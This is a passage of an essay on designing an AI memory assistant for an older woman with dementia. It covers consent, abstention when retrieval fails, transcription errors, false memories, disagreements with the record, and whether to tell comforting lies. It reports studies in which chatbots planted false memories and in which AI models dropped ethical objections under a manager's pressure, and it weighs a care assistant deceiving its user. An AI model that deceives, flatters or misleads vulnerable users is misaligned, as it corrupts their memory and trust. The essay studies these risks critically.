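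| Friday 22 January | Ruth puts the device in a drawer. Her daughter leaves it there until they have talked. It turns out that the light bothered her at night. | The sign, the reason and the new place for the device |
| Monday 25 January | They discuss sharing. Because the daughter would be the one reading, the friend leads the conversation. Ruth agrees to share appointments. | The limits, in Ruth's words |
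| Monday 1 February | Ruth hears the notes from the month, including the drawer, and decides whether to keep the device, restrict it or give it back. | The decision and the date of the next talk |

Nobody asks Ruth about letting the assistant act for her, because she doesn't need that yet and a fifth discussion would tire her. If she keeps the device, a short conversation once a month seems reasonable for the rest of the winter, in addition to the quarterly reading of her support agreement.

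The schedule takes a fair amount of two people's time, and someone with no daughter or friend nearby could not follow it. A memory clinic or a charity might supply the second person, but the company that sells the device should not.

### Consent that only looks valid

A relative often buys the device, opens the account in their own name and accepts the terms before the device arrives. If Ruth's daughter did this, the company would have a record of consent that Ruth never gave. In England, a daughter has no general power to consent for her mother. She would need formal authority, such as a power of attorney for health and welfare, which would take effect only if Ruth could not decide for herself.

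Paperwork can encourage the mistake. Carpenter (2019), in *INFORMED CONSENT IN CLINICAL TRIALS FOR PERSONS WITH DEMENTIA*, describes a pilot trial in nursing homes with a seven-page consent form. The form was written for residents' legal representatives, though some residents could make their own decisions, and the required legal wording put people off. An account page that asks only for the name of "the carer" reflects the same assumption that someone else will decide. Consent signed once by a relative is also likely to stand indefinitely, because the relative does not live with the recorder and has little reason to reconsider.

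Agreement that depends on who is asking is harder to spot. Suppose that over several weeks Ruth's daughter and a friend of Ruth's each ask her ten times whether she is happy with the device, and she says yes to her daughter nine times and to her friend four times. The combined total of 13 out of 20 looks like lukewarm consent, but the difference between the two sets of answers suggests that Ruth wants to please her daughter or is afraid of seeming ungrateful for a present. The Code treats different answers to different people as a reason to consider involving a professional, because the person may be telling each of them what they want to hear.

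Before that, someone with no stake in the answer could ask Ruth an open question, such as what she would do with the device if it were up to her. Her answers may differ only because her daughter always asks in the morning and her friend after lunch, so the two should swap times before drawing conclusions. Until they know, they should follow the more cautious answer and leave the recorder off.

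## Answering questions about the person's own past

If Ruth keeps the assistant, she will mostly use it to ask questions. When a chatbot gives her the wrong capital of Peru, she can look it up or ask almost anyone, but she can't check what Dr Patel told her on 13 January that way. Jawaid and colleagues therefore regard a fluent invention about someone's past as a corrupted memory and not just a poor answer. Ruth might take the wrong dose because of such an invention, and then tell her daughter about the dose as something she remembers.

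### How REMORA decides whether to answer

REMORA has the most detailed published design for preventing invented memories. It uses four kinds of search to find stored entries, and the language model must then either answer from those entries alone or abstain, which means replying that the memory is not available.

An assistant needs a separate rule for when to decline to answer, because a search nearly always finds something. Suppose Ruth asks what she decided about the lease, but she has never discussed one. The search still ranks her entries, and the top one may be a chat about a neighbour's rent. REMORA relies on its language model to detect that this entry doesn't answer her question, but a model that sometimes invents answers may not detect this reliably. The published algorithm also includes a minimum score, below which the system would decline without consulting the model, but the prototype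 doesn't have this cutoff yet. Jawaid and colleagues put it first among the improvements they want to make.

The cutoff may be hard to add. REMORA's combined score reflects only an entry's rank on each list, so the top entry gets 1/61 whether it is a perfect match or just the best of a poor set. A useful cutoff would probably have to be based on the underlying measures, such as how close the question and the entry are in meaning.

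Jawaid and colleagues have built a test of this with 25 conversations and 250 questions. Seventy of the questions are about things nobody mentioned, because a test made up only of answerable questions would favour a system that always answers. They plan to count two errors separately: answering when nothing supports the answer, and declining when the right entry was there. They have not yet published any results, so it is not yet known how often REMORA finds the right entry, keeps to the evidence or declines when it should.

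In the pilot, ten people who reported memory difficulties, but whose diagnoses were not checked, had short scripted conversations and later asked the system about details. Direct questions usually brought up the relevant memory, and participants found short answers easier to use than long ones. This suggests that people can learn how the system works after a brief explanation, but it provides little evidence of how often the system would mislead someone who used it for months.

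### Wrong words in the transcript

Jawaid and colleagues did measure the first step, turning speech into text. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person actually said. The researchers used public recordings of people reading aloud and added noise or echo to some of them.

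| Recording | Word error rate | Replaced | Left out | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Light echo | 10.03% | 9.31% | 0.33% | 0.40% |
| Heavy noise | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| Harder speakers and recordings | 12.33% | 11.29% | 0.40% | 0.64% |

The researchers transcribed only part of each collection, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. The echo result may matter most for Ruth, because even a mild echo, like that of an ordinary room, reduced accuracy almost as much as heavy noise did. Real conversation is also harder to transcribe than reading aloud, because people interrupt one another and trail off.

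These rates are per word, so the chance of an error somewhere in a whole instruction is higher. If errors were independent, a 12-word sentence would have about a 51% chance of at least one error at the clean-speech rate (1 − 0.943¹²), and about a 79% chance at the rate for harder speakers. In practice errors cluster, and many are harmless, such as "a" for "the". But a number or the name of a medicine is usually a single word, and the rest of the sentence gives few clues when it is wrong.

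More than nine in ten of the errors were replacements, which are more dangerous than omissions. Ruth or her daughter would know to ask about "Take … milligrams at night" because it is obviously incomplete, but "Take fifty milligrams at night" looks complete. The software files it under the wrong meaning and later retrieves it as evidence. A replacement can also hide an entry. If the transcript has an ordinary word in place of a tablet's name, a search for that name will miss the entry, and the assistant may report that it found no record of the conversation.

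The link from an answer to its source cannot reveal such an error, because the source contains the same misheard word. REMORA also links to the whole conversation rather than the relevant sentence, so a person with poor memory has to search through a forty-minute appointment to find it.

A short audio clip would be better evidence, since Ruth could hear Dr Patel say "fifteen". Keeping recordings of people's voices invades their privacy more than keeping text, so it makes sense to save clips only for doses, dates and similar details. An easier precaution is to show the doctor those details before the appointment ends and ask whether they are right. This takes a few seconds, and the doctor can correct any mistake immediately.

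### Two forerunners from MIT

REMORA builds on two wearable systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Memoro*, from the MIT Media Lab, describes a headset that records speech and answers spoken questions about it. The headset can also infer from the conversation what the wearer needs. In a study of 20 people, Memoro increased their confidence in what they recalled and gave answers 85% shorter than an ordinary language model's. The added confidence helps only if the answers are right. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore a later version in daily life for ten days and used its memory functions more than 460 times, or about 4.6 times per person per day.

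In *MemPal* (2025), Maniar, Chan and colleagues tested a camera worn round the neck that helps people find things at home. Software turns the pictures into a written diary, and a voice answers questions such as "Where are my keys?" The answer reports where the object "was last seen", which is good wording because someone may have moved the keys since. If the system cannot find the object in its diary, it replies "I'm not sure."

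Fifteen people aged 62 to 96 tried MemPal. Three had mild cognitive impairment, and four felt their memory was declining. Each person put 20 objects around the home and began looking for them 40 minutes later. They looked for some objects with no help, some with spoken answers and some with pictures. Of the 92 spoken answers, 66 (72%) were correct. When the researchers counted only the searches with a correct answer, people found 97% of the objects, compared with 81% unaided. When wrong answers were included, the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.054), though people still searched fewer rooms. The comparison that includes wrong answers is more relevant to a buyer, who will receive both kinds.

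### What 95% accuracy means over a week

Suppose Ruth asks ten questions a day and the assistant gets 95% of them right. She would get 3.5 wrong answers out of 70 each week. If she asked questions as often as people used the later Memoro, she would get about 1.6 wrong answers a week. If she asked ten a day and the assistant were as accurate as MemPal, she would get almost 20. Most of these mistakes would be trivial, but Ruth couldn't tell which ones mattered.

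The assistant can give fewer wrong answers by declining some questions, if it can tell which of its answers are unreliable. For example, declining the tenth of questions it is least sure of might prevent 2.5 of the 3.5 wrong answers, and declining the least certain fifth might prevent 3. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them for a memory assistant, but it is typical for the second tenth to contain far fewer errors than the first.

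| Share of questions declined | Answers a week | Wrong answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One in ten | 63 | 1 | 4.5 |
| One in five | 56 | 0.5 | 11 |

The first seven refusals are worthwhile. They prevent 2.5 wrong answers and withhold 4.5 right ones, or fewer than two right answers lost for each mistake avoided. The next seven prevent only 0.5 wrong answers and withhold another 6.5 right ones, or 13 lost for each mistake avoided. If the assistant's uncertainty estimates were useless and it declined at random, refusing one question in ten would leave 3.15 wrong answers and withhold 6.65 right ones.

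Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm if Ruth acts on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of withholding a right one. Declining is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

For the name of a television programme, *H* and *C* may be about equal, so the assistant should answer unless it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong dose would be 99 times as bad as having to look at the label, the assistant should decline whenever the chance of error is above 1%. A single cutoff for every subject will therefore make the assistant decline too many questions about television or answer too many about medicine. REMORA gives its language model the same instructions for both subjects.

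Refusing to answer can cause problems that the table does not show. Ruth may ring her daughter seven more times a week, or decide that the device is useless and put it away. She may also take "I have no record of that" to mean that it never happened. More specific wording can help. The assistant can distinguish "I wasn't recording on Tuesday" from "I recorded Tuesday's appointment, but I can't find a dose in it", and in the second case it can also suggest checking the label on the box. A recording may also fail without Ruth knowing. REMORA shows failed recordings on the screen, because Jawaid and colleagues think the worst thing a memory assistant can do is let someone believe it captured a conversation when it did not.

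### Whether an assistant can plant false memories

A wrong answer may affect what Ruth remembers after the conversation ends. Psychologists have known for decades that misleading questions can change people's memories, and several recent experiments have looked for the same effect with AI. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or subtly false summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or subtly misleading chatbot. The false summary gave people false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot gave them significantly more. Conversation seems to make people more likely to remember misinformation as true, which is a reason for an assistant to state the fact without discussing it further. The experiment tested memory immediately, and the article had no personal importance to participants,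 as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment summarised by MIT Media Lab, 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or versions that AI had edited or animated. Those who saw AI-generated videos of edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals, and were more confident in them. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, the researchers had told everyone at the start that they would see AI-made content. A label is therefore weak protection, and a memory assistant should leave Ruth's photographs as they are, even if it could make them sharper or prettier.

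In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of which were misleading. Those who used a chatbot that generated its own replies formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and still had as many a week later.

The researchers in these experiments supplied the falsehoods on purpose. An honest assistant will mislead people less often, so the results are better evidence of what a mistake can do to someone's memory than of how often mistakes will happen. Two other studies used ordinary chatbots. One of them, *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), asked 184 people to think of ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and a week later asked them who had produced what. When the chatbot had supplied the idea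 and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. People also overrated their own accuracy. If Daniel hears an answer from the assistant and writes it in his diary in his own words, he might make the same mistake a month later and take it for something he remembered.

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write witness statements with help from GPT. Half used unmodified GPT, and in that group, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote. The other half used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses, and their sense of clarity matched their actual recall better. The study was small and had no group without AI, but its findings fit the existing practice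 of interviewers, who ask "What do you remember about the appointment?" before mentioning any details. An assistant could do this for Daniel when he wants to practise remembering, but in a pharmacy he probably just wants the answer.

None of these experiments was designed to test people with memory impairment. Ruth might be more vulnerable because she has fewer memories to check a false suggestion against. But she may also forget the suggestion by the next day, which a healthy student would not.

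An assistant that stores what the user says can end up reinforcing its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly tells Ruth that her next appointment is at four. She repeats this to her daughter while the device is recording, and the assistant stores the remark as a new entry. The next time Ruth asks, two entries support four o'clock, and they look independent. A designer can prevent this by marking anything the user says soon after hearing an answer as a possible repetition and not counting it as new evidence.

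### When the user and the record disagree

Ruth will eventually tell the assistant that it is wrong. It should first show her who said what, and when. It should then let her give her own version, and keep both versions with the name of the person each came from. It should also tell her whether its answer comes from someone's words or from its own inference, and defer to her if it is an inference.

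A record that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a person who has dementia, if the person is reliable enough on the subject. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and Ruth's errors are independent of the record's. If Ruth is right 50% of the time on the subject, the record is wrong in 5% of their disagreements. If she is right 90% of the time, it is wrong in 32% of them (0.045 out of 0.14). On a subject where she is right 98% of the time, such as which of her friends she enjoys seeing, it is wrong in 72%. Her reliability depends on the subject, and nobody can tell from her diagnosis how reliable she is on a particular question.

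Memory software usually handles disagreement differently. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a common memory system for AI agents, under which "later contradicting memories replace earlier ones". This works well when a user moves house and gives a new address, but if Ruth contradicts her doctor, the doctor's words disappear. REMORA is better because it keeps the old version on file, but it answers with the corrected one. That suits a misheard name, the example Jawaid and colleagues give. For a dose, the assistant should keep giving both versions until someone has checked.

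Suppose first that Ruth is right. The record lists her lunch club on Thursdays, based on a note she made in January, but she says it has moved to Friday. Her friend told her by phone, when nothing was recording. An assistant that insisted on Thursday might well persuade her, because she knows her memory is poor. She would then turn up to an empty room, having learned to distrust a correct memory. If the assistant answers "Your note from January has Thursday, and you've just told me Friday", she can ring her friend to check. A mistake about the day would do little harm, so the assistant can also start using Friday in its reminders straight away.

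An assistant should be more restrained with its inferences, because nobody told it the disputed claim. Daniel's assistant might conclude from three missed sessions that he has given up physiotherapy, when he has actually moved it to Wednesdays. He may not know there is a conclusion to correct. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT has much more influence than its users over what goes into its memory of them. When Daniel objects, the assistant should drop the conclusion and not bring it back the following week based on the same three absences.

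Suppose Ruth confabulates, meaning she sincerely fills a gap in her memory with something false. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, confabulation is most common in severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, and the invented memories often fit the person's life well. Relatives may not recognise confabulation. One carer told Maniar and colleagues that a man with memory problems "lies daily", because he claimed to have things he did not.

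Ruth is certain that Dr Patel told her to double her evening tablet, but in the recording he tells her to stay on one. The assistant can play the recording, note that Ruth remembers it differently, and suggest that she ring the surgery or the pharmacist before taking a second tablet. It should not tell her that she is confused, since it may have attached the wrong recording or missed a later call. But it should not accept her version just to be agreeable either. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants for this weakness with questions that refer casually to invented memories ("Do you remember…"), to see whether they accept the memory or make clear that they have no such information.

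Accusations are harder because they involve someone else. Another carer told Maniar and colleagues about a mother-in-law whose purse often went missing and who was convinced that a thief had taken it. She could spend the night turning out her room when the purse was in the closet all along. An assistant with a camera could tell her, "I last saw your purse in the closet at three o'clock. Shall we look there?" This gives her something to do without supporting or disputing the accusation. If the purse is not there, the assistant has no more information than she does, but it has not told her that nobody took it.

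The assistant usually cannot tell whether Ruth is right, as she is about Friday, or wrong, as she is about the tablet. The best argument for these steps is that they work tolerably in both cases. However, someone who confabulates often will build up a long list of disputed entries, and hearing two versions of everything is tiring, so it is reasonable for the assistant to mention a dispute only when the difference would change what Ruth does. Some true answers would also cause her pain, and whether to withhold those is a separate question.

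### Correcting and deleting

Keeping both versions is right for a correction, but Ruth may want an entry deleted entirely, such as a friend's remark about her divorce. REMORA can then remove every trace of it at once, including any citation of it in past answers.

That covers REMORA's own database, but outside companies supply the speech recognition and the language models, and Jawaid and colleagues have not checked whether copies remain in those companies' logs. REMORA also stores the transcript separately from the entries drawn from it, so a user who wants a remark erased needs to know that it has been deleted from both. Until someone has checked the logs, an honest deletion message would be "I have removed this from your record", without a promise that no other copy exists.

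A mistaken deletion is also the one error that nobody can undo. If Ruth is convinced one evening that she never saw a neurologist, she might erase the only account of what the neurologist told her. Refusing would reduce her control over the record, so the assistant should stop using the entry in its answers at once. If the entry contains medical instructions, the assistant could then tell her what they are and ask again the next morning before erasing it permanently. It can erase the friend's remark about her divorce immediately.

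## Deciding what to say when the truth causes distress

Even when its record is right, an assistant may have to decide whether to pass it on. Suppose Ruth's husband, Tom, died in 2019, and in a few years she asks the assistant where he is. An assistant that answers strictly from the record would give her the date of his death. She might hear it as news, grieve, forget, and ask again an hour later.

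Beliefs like Ruth's are common. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) reports that between 20% and 70% of people with dementia have beliefs that differ from those of the people around them. The report presents the findings of an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity. The inquiry's 21-member panel included people with dementia and family carers. When recent memories are missing, people may use older ones to make sense of the present, so a widow may believe she is living in a year when her husband still went to work.

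### From the whole truth to a lie

The panel arranged five possible responses on a scale from telling the whole truth to lying. The table adds silence, which is always an option for a machine.

| Response | What the assistant might answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | "Tom died in 2019. You were with him." | Ruth grieves with nobody in the room |
| Ask about the feeling | "You're thinking about Tom. What did you want to tell him?" | She notices that it hasn't answered |
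| Redirect | "Shall I play the song from your wedding?" | She still needs whatever she wanted him for |
| Stay silent | Nothing | She thinks the device is broken, or that something is wrong |
| Go along with the belief | "He does work hard, doesn't he?" | She waits up for him |
| State a falsehood | "He's at work. He'll be home at six." | Six o'clock comes |

The lower half of the scale is less orderly than it looks. The panel gives the example of Nora, a care-home resident searching for her dead husband, John. A carer who goes along with Nora says it is only half past two, so it makes sense that John is still at work. A carer who lies says it is only half past two and John is at work. The panel distinguishes the two because the first carer accepts a story Nora began, while the second starts one. That may matter to the carer's conscience, but Nora has the same false belief either way. Even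 the carer who redirects her says something untrue, by beginning with "I'm not sure".

### What staff and families do

In 2006, Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 care-home nursing staff, of whom 98% admitted lying to residents with dementia and 85% wanted guidelines. The researchers wrote twelve guidelines, which FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* reproduces. A therapeutic lie is told to benefit the person who hears it. The guidelines for staff include documenting when they should not lie and learning alternatives to lying. In a smaller survey, *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), 20 of 29 respondents had lied to someone who lacked capacity, and only 15 thought the guidelines gave ethical guidance.

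Surveys miss the lies that people tell without noticing. For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two English hospital wards for people with moderate to severe dementia. She counted anything short of the whole truth as an untruth, and in 338 hours she recorded 250 untruths by 63 staff, about one every 80 minutes. Outright lies were the most common kind, and none was part of a care plan. When a patient asked where his wife was, a nurse who knew the wife was dead promised to tell him as soon as she saw her, and he walked away satisfied.

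Murray and colleagues conclude that a lie helps when the speaker is warm and wants to meet the patient's needs. One nurse instead wanted to finish her medicine round, and told a patient that the patient's daughter had rung to insist she take her painkillers. The patient later spat them out. The study recorded only untruths, so it cannot show whether an equally warm truthful answer would have worked as well.

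Families lie too. Murray and colleagues cite a four-year study by Blum, which found that people caring for a relative at home routinely used deception, mainly for informal social control. In *Care That Matters*, care-home staff describe feeling forced to lie because relatives had hidden the truth. One resident who asked for her husband, who had been dead for several years, was told that he was at the cottage with their son.

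### What people with dementia want

Some people with dementia accept lies under certain conditions. *Telling a ‘good or white lie’* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports group discussions in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems first rejected all lies, then allowed them if the only purpose was to prevent distress. One saw no good in making a bereaved woman suffer when "she'll forget all about it again". But they thought a lie was never acceptable if the person was likely to become aware of it. One participant wanted to hear about deaths "because I'm at that stage", meaning early enough to take the news in.

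The interviews in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (Day, James and colleagues, 2011) had a similar result. Participants found lies acceptable when told in the person's best interest, and their judgment depended partly on whether the person would notice the lie and why the carer told it. In both studies, participants were still able to discuss the matter, and were partly judging for people with worse dementia or for themselves later on. Some of Casey and colleagues' participants also said the idea of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable and less in control.

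### For and against a comforting untruth

Most widows learn of the death once, and their grief slowly becomes bearable. Ruth could forget the death but remain distressed, since emotional memory can survive when memory for recent facts does not. She would be miserable all afternoon without knowing why, and no better prepared for the next time she asked. The main argument for an untruth is that the truth hurts her each time and does her no lasting good. *Ethical Deception?* goes further, arguing that respect for people with dementia can require withholding the truth, and in limited circumstances lying, because the usual duty of truthfulness assumes a listener with ordinary cognition.

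Telling the truth sometimes helps, although the argument rests on the assumption that it always fails. In one version of Nora's story, staff take her to her room, go through photographs of John with her and tell her about the beautiful funeral she attended. She grieves, but she is also relieved, because she can stop searching for him. A lie would have kept her searching. Lying can also hide what a person needs. Someone who asks for her mother may be in pain or frightened, and Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking whether there is something she wants to tell her mother.

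Lying also risks damaging trust, and a lie told for Ruth's comfort can easily become one told for the carer's convenience. The nurse hurrying through her medicine round probably thought she was acting in her patient's interest. Keeping up a fiction can harm carers too. One who always went along with her mother's beliefs told the panel, "So all of your life becomes untrue."

The panel advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and move away from it only if it causes "unnecessary distress". Carers are to judge this partly by trial and error. If the truth caused mild confusion last time, it is worth trying again. If it made things much worse, they should wait a good while before another attempt. They should give consistent answers and write down what works. They should lie outright only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm. The Alzheimer's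 Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* gives much the same advice and compares such lies to antipsychotic drugs, which also call for extreme care. *A Tangled Web* (2021) accepts that benevolent deception can be justified but argues that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help.

This seems right for a human carer, but it relies on someone who can watch Nora's face, hold her hand and try something else if the first answer goes badly.

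### When the speaker is the person's memory

Ruth's daughter can tell a white lie about Tom and still be believed about tablets, because Ruth has known her for fifty years. Ruth has no such history with the assistant, and she relies on it for facts she cannot check. If she asked about Tom three times a day and had a 1% chance of seeing through each lie, she would have about a 60% chance of catching at least one within a month (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). She might forget the lie but still distrust the assistant. Her daughter would remember it and have reason to wonder what else the assistant was making up.

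A deliberate falsehood also damages the record. "He's at work" has no source to link to, so the assistant would have to omit the link or invent one. If it then stored its own reply, it could later retrieve the lie as evidence. Human lies create the same problem. If the device records a paid carer telling Ruth that Tom is at work, a later search for Tom's whereabouts may rank that remark first because it is recent and matches the question. The assistant would then repeat a comforting untruth as fact, so families that use such untruths need a way to mark them.

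An assistant can be consistent, which the panel asked of families and staff. It also lacks one common reason for lying, which is being tired of repeating an answer. Julian De Freitas writes in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* that AI companions "do not tire of answering the same question". But giving the same answer every time is a mistake when the person's state of mind changes. The panel heard of a woman who was upset by the truth when she was living in the past but could discuss it easily when she was living in the present. De Freitas also warns that agreeable language models could reinforce delusions, so a model with no policy may go along with whatever Ruth believes.

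Dreiman, in *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* (2021), would let a care assistant deceive as a last resort, when the person's cognitive ability is low and the answer has little influence on their care. For example, Sam, who has dementia, asks when his long-dead mother is coming to visit. Past experience suggests that the truth would leave him depressed and angry, so the assistant should avoid the question if it can and may deceive him if it can't. If Sally asks the same question as a joke, deceiving her would be wrong. The assistant would have to tell Sam and Sally apart by their voices, and recognize when Sam is having a better day. The answer also isn't always minor, because Sam might go out to meet his mother.

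An AI model can't be relied on to catch a bad policy. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four AI models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait for a bus that never comes. The prompts ranged from a neutral question to one in which an experienced ward manager, whose team was in favour, asked for help. Kolb measured how many of seven ethical points each answer covered, such as the fact that the residents are being misled. Between the first prompt and the last, GPT-5's average fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Some fall is natural, since the manager asked for practical help, not an ethical opinion. The study was also small, an AI model did the scoring, and newer models may do better. Still, a relative who typed "we've all agreed to tell Mum he's at work" might well get no objection.

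The safest rule is for the assistant never to say that Tom is alive. It may ask about him, offer a memory or fetch someone, without volunteering that he has died. This is stricter than the rule for carers, and it will sometimes cause distress that a kind nurse would have avoided with a fib. It also isn't fully honest, because leaving something out can mislead. But people can still tell Ruth a comforting untruth if they judge it necessary, and she and they will still be able to rely on the record.

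### Saying that it is an AI

Kuo (2026), in *The hidden dangers of AI voice assistants in elder care*, describes a lonely 82-year-old woman who began to smile again. She explained to everyone that her son now spoke to her each morning, but the voice came from an AI assistant that he had set up on her phone. This is a single anecdote, but mistaking an AI for a person can have grave consequences. One man died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had invited him.

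The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, but that is little use to Ruth, who may not remember it. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though a plain memory assistant may fall outside its definition of a companion.

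The company behind ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people living alone, makes the broader promise in its code of ethics that the AI "will never misrepresent itself as a human being". According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), the robot will remind a user that it is not human. Two of the paper's authors work for the company. The robot was not designed for people with dementia.

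It makes sense for the assistant to identify itself the first time Ruth speaks to it each day, whenever she asks, and whenever she seems to take it for a person, for example by calling it Tom. A reminder before every answer would be tiresome, and she would soon stop noticing it. "I'm the memory assistant, a computer program" is enough, and the same words can go on Ruth's handwritten label on the device. The assistant should never use the voice of a relative, living or dead, even if the family asks, because hearing that voice would undermine each reminder that she is talking to a program.

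Learning that the voice is not her son's might hurt someone like Kuo's patient as much as news of a death. But here the product causes the false belief, so the remedy is to redesign the product rather than protect the belief.

### Instructions Ruth could leave

Carers usually have to guess what someone would have wanted to hear. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on robots and deception, notes that others commonly make these decisions for people with dementia without negotiating with them. The panel recommended asking people in advance for their views on truth-telling. Ruth can give hers now, while she remembers that Tom is dead and can imagine forgetting it.

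> 1. If I ask where Tom is, ask me what I wanted him for, or offer me a story about him.
> 2. If I ask again, offer to ring my daughter or my friend.
> 3. If I ask straight out whether he has died, tell me the truth in a sentence or two, and ring one of them.
> 4. If my daughter finds that the truth leaves me badly upset, answer that question with "I'd like your daughter to talk to you about that" and ring her. After three months, she should try telling me the truth again when she is with me.
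> 5. Never tell me that he is alive, on his way, or somewhere I could go to find him.
> 6. Never use these rules for my health, my medicines, my money, or whether you are a machine. Tell me the truth about those.
> 7. Show this to anyone who looks after me.

Under the fourth instruction, Ruth's daughter judges distress because the assistant cannot do so reliably through a microphone. The sixth instruction follows Dreiman, who rules out deception whenever an answer strongly influences someone's care.

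The procedure can fail at the first step, when the assistant has to recognise what Ruth is asking. "Where's Tom?" may be a question about her husband's grave or his photograph, or about a neighbour's boy with the same name. If she knows that her husband is dead, a soothing question about her feelings will insult her.

It also assumes that someone answers the phone. If no one does at three in the morning, the third instruction could leave Ruth alone with the news. Waiting until breakfast to answer her may not be kinder, because refusing to say whether her husband is dead nearly tells her that he is, and she may spend the night imagining how it happened.

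The fifth instruction is hardest to follow when she has her coat on to meet him at the station. A lie might keep her indoors, and the panel would probably allow a carer to tell one. The assistant can truthfully tell her that it is dark and that it is ringing her daughter, but this may not stop her from going out.

Finally, Ruth may change her mind. The panel heard of many people whose opinions changed substantially in later years, through dementia or ordinary personal development. Ruth may have written "tell me the truth" at 74, then at 79 plead with the assistant to say that Tom is coming home. It is not obvious which request the assistant should follow.

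## Choosing between earlier and present wishes

Ruth's plea at 79 to hear that Tom is coming home conflicts with what she wrote at 74. A memory assistant makes such conflicts hard to ignore because it keeps her old wishes word for word while she changes. A similar conflict can arise over food. Suppose Ruth gave up meat in her twenties. At 79 she has moderate Alzheimer's disease, and for some years she has let the assistant order her groceries. One day she asks it for bacon. She remembers none of the dozens of remarks in its record about why she doesn't eat animals.

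Care homes already face this problem. *Shifting identities* (2025), from Vegetarian for Life, a British charity for older vegetarians and vegans, describes Oscar, a Swedish vegan with Alzheimer's disease. His care home served him vegan meals, as his wife wished, until someone gave him meatballs by mistake. He enjoyed them, noticed for the first time that other residents ate differently, and refused vegetables from then on. His wife believed the disease had distorted him. An ethics committee decided that he should have the meat, according to the charity's *Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia* (2024).

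Swedish care staff seem to lean the same way. Harnett and Möllergren (2026) interviewed 17 of them in six groups for *Before, Behind and Beyond*. One group had served pork, and later beer, to a Muslim woman who insisted on eating what everyone else at the table had, and her family agreed. Another resident, a lifelong teetotaller, loved the liqueur at a tasting, but his wife was distraught. When a resident at a different home asked for wine, staff served fruit juice that looked like it. The staff interviewed had no settled view of which habits to protect. The study did not include interviews with residents or their families.

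Some of these apparent conflicts are misunderstandings. Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* points out that a person may want the food on a neighbour's plate without realising that it is meat. Many vegetarians also say "sausage" when they mean the vegetarian kind. The assistant should therefore ask Ruth which kind of bacon she means. She may answer that she wants real bacon.

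### What is good for a life and what feels good now

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give priority to Ruth's earlier wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out his argument, which depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. Critical interests concern having what one values come true, even if one isn't there to experience it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Ruth's pleasure in bacon is an experiential interest, while her wish to have no part in killing animals is a critical one. Dworkin holds that her critical interests remain her most important ones even when she can no longer understand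 them.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, also argues from autonomy, which he thinks matters because it lets people shape a whole life around their own character and convictions. Its point can't be that everyone knows their own interests best, since people are free to smoke even if they agree that smoking is bad for them. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life in this way, but she could when she wrote down her wishes, and following them respects what he calls her precedent autonomy. He accepts the harsh consequence that if a patient once refused life-prolonging treatment in the event of dementia and now pleads for it, her right to autonomy requires others to deny her plea, though they may have other reasons to grant it.

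This gives Ruth's vegetarianism only limited support, because Dworkin requires that the person actually made a past decision about the circumstances they are now in, and he rules out inferring one from habits. Ruth's fifty years without meat and her remarks about abattoirs would not be enough unless she had also decided what should happen if she developed dementia and asked for meat. Dworkin also leaves full authority with people whose dementia is mild and whose choices are reasonably stable.

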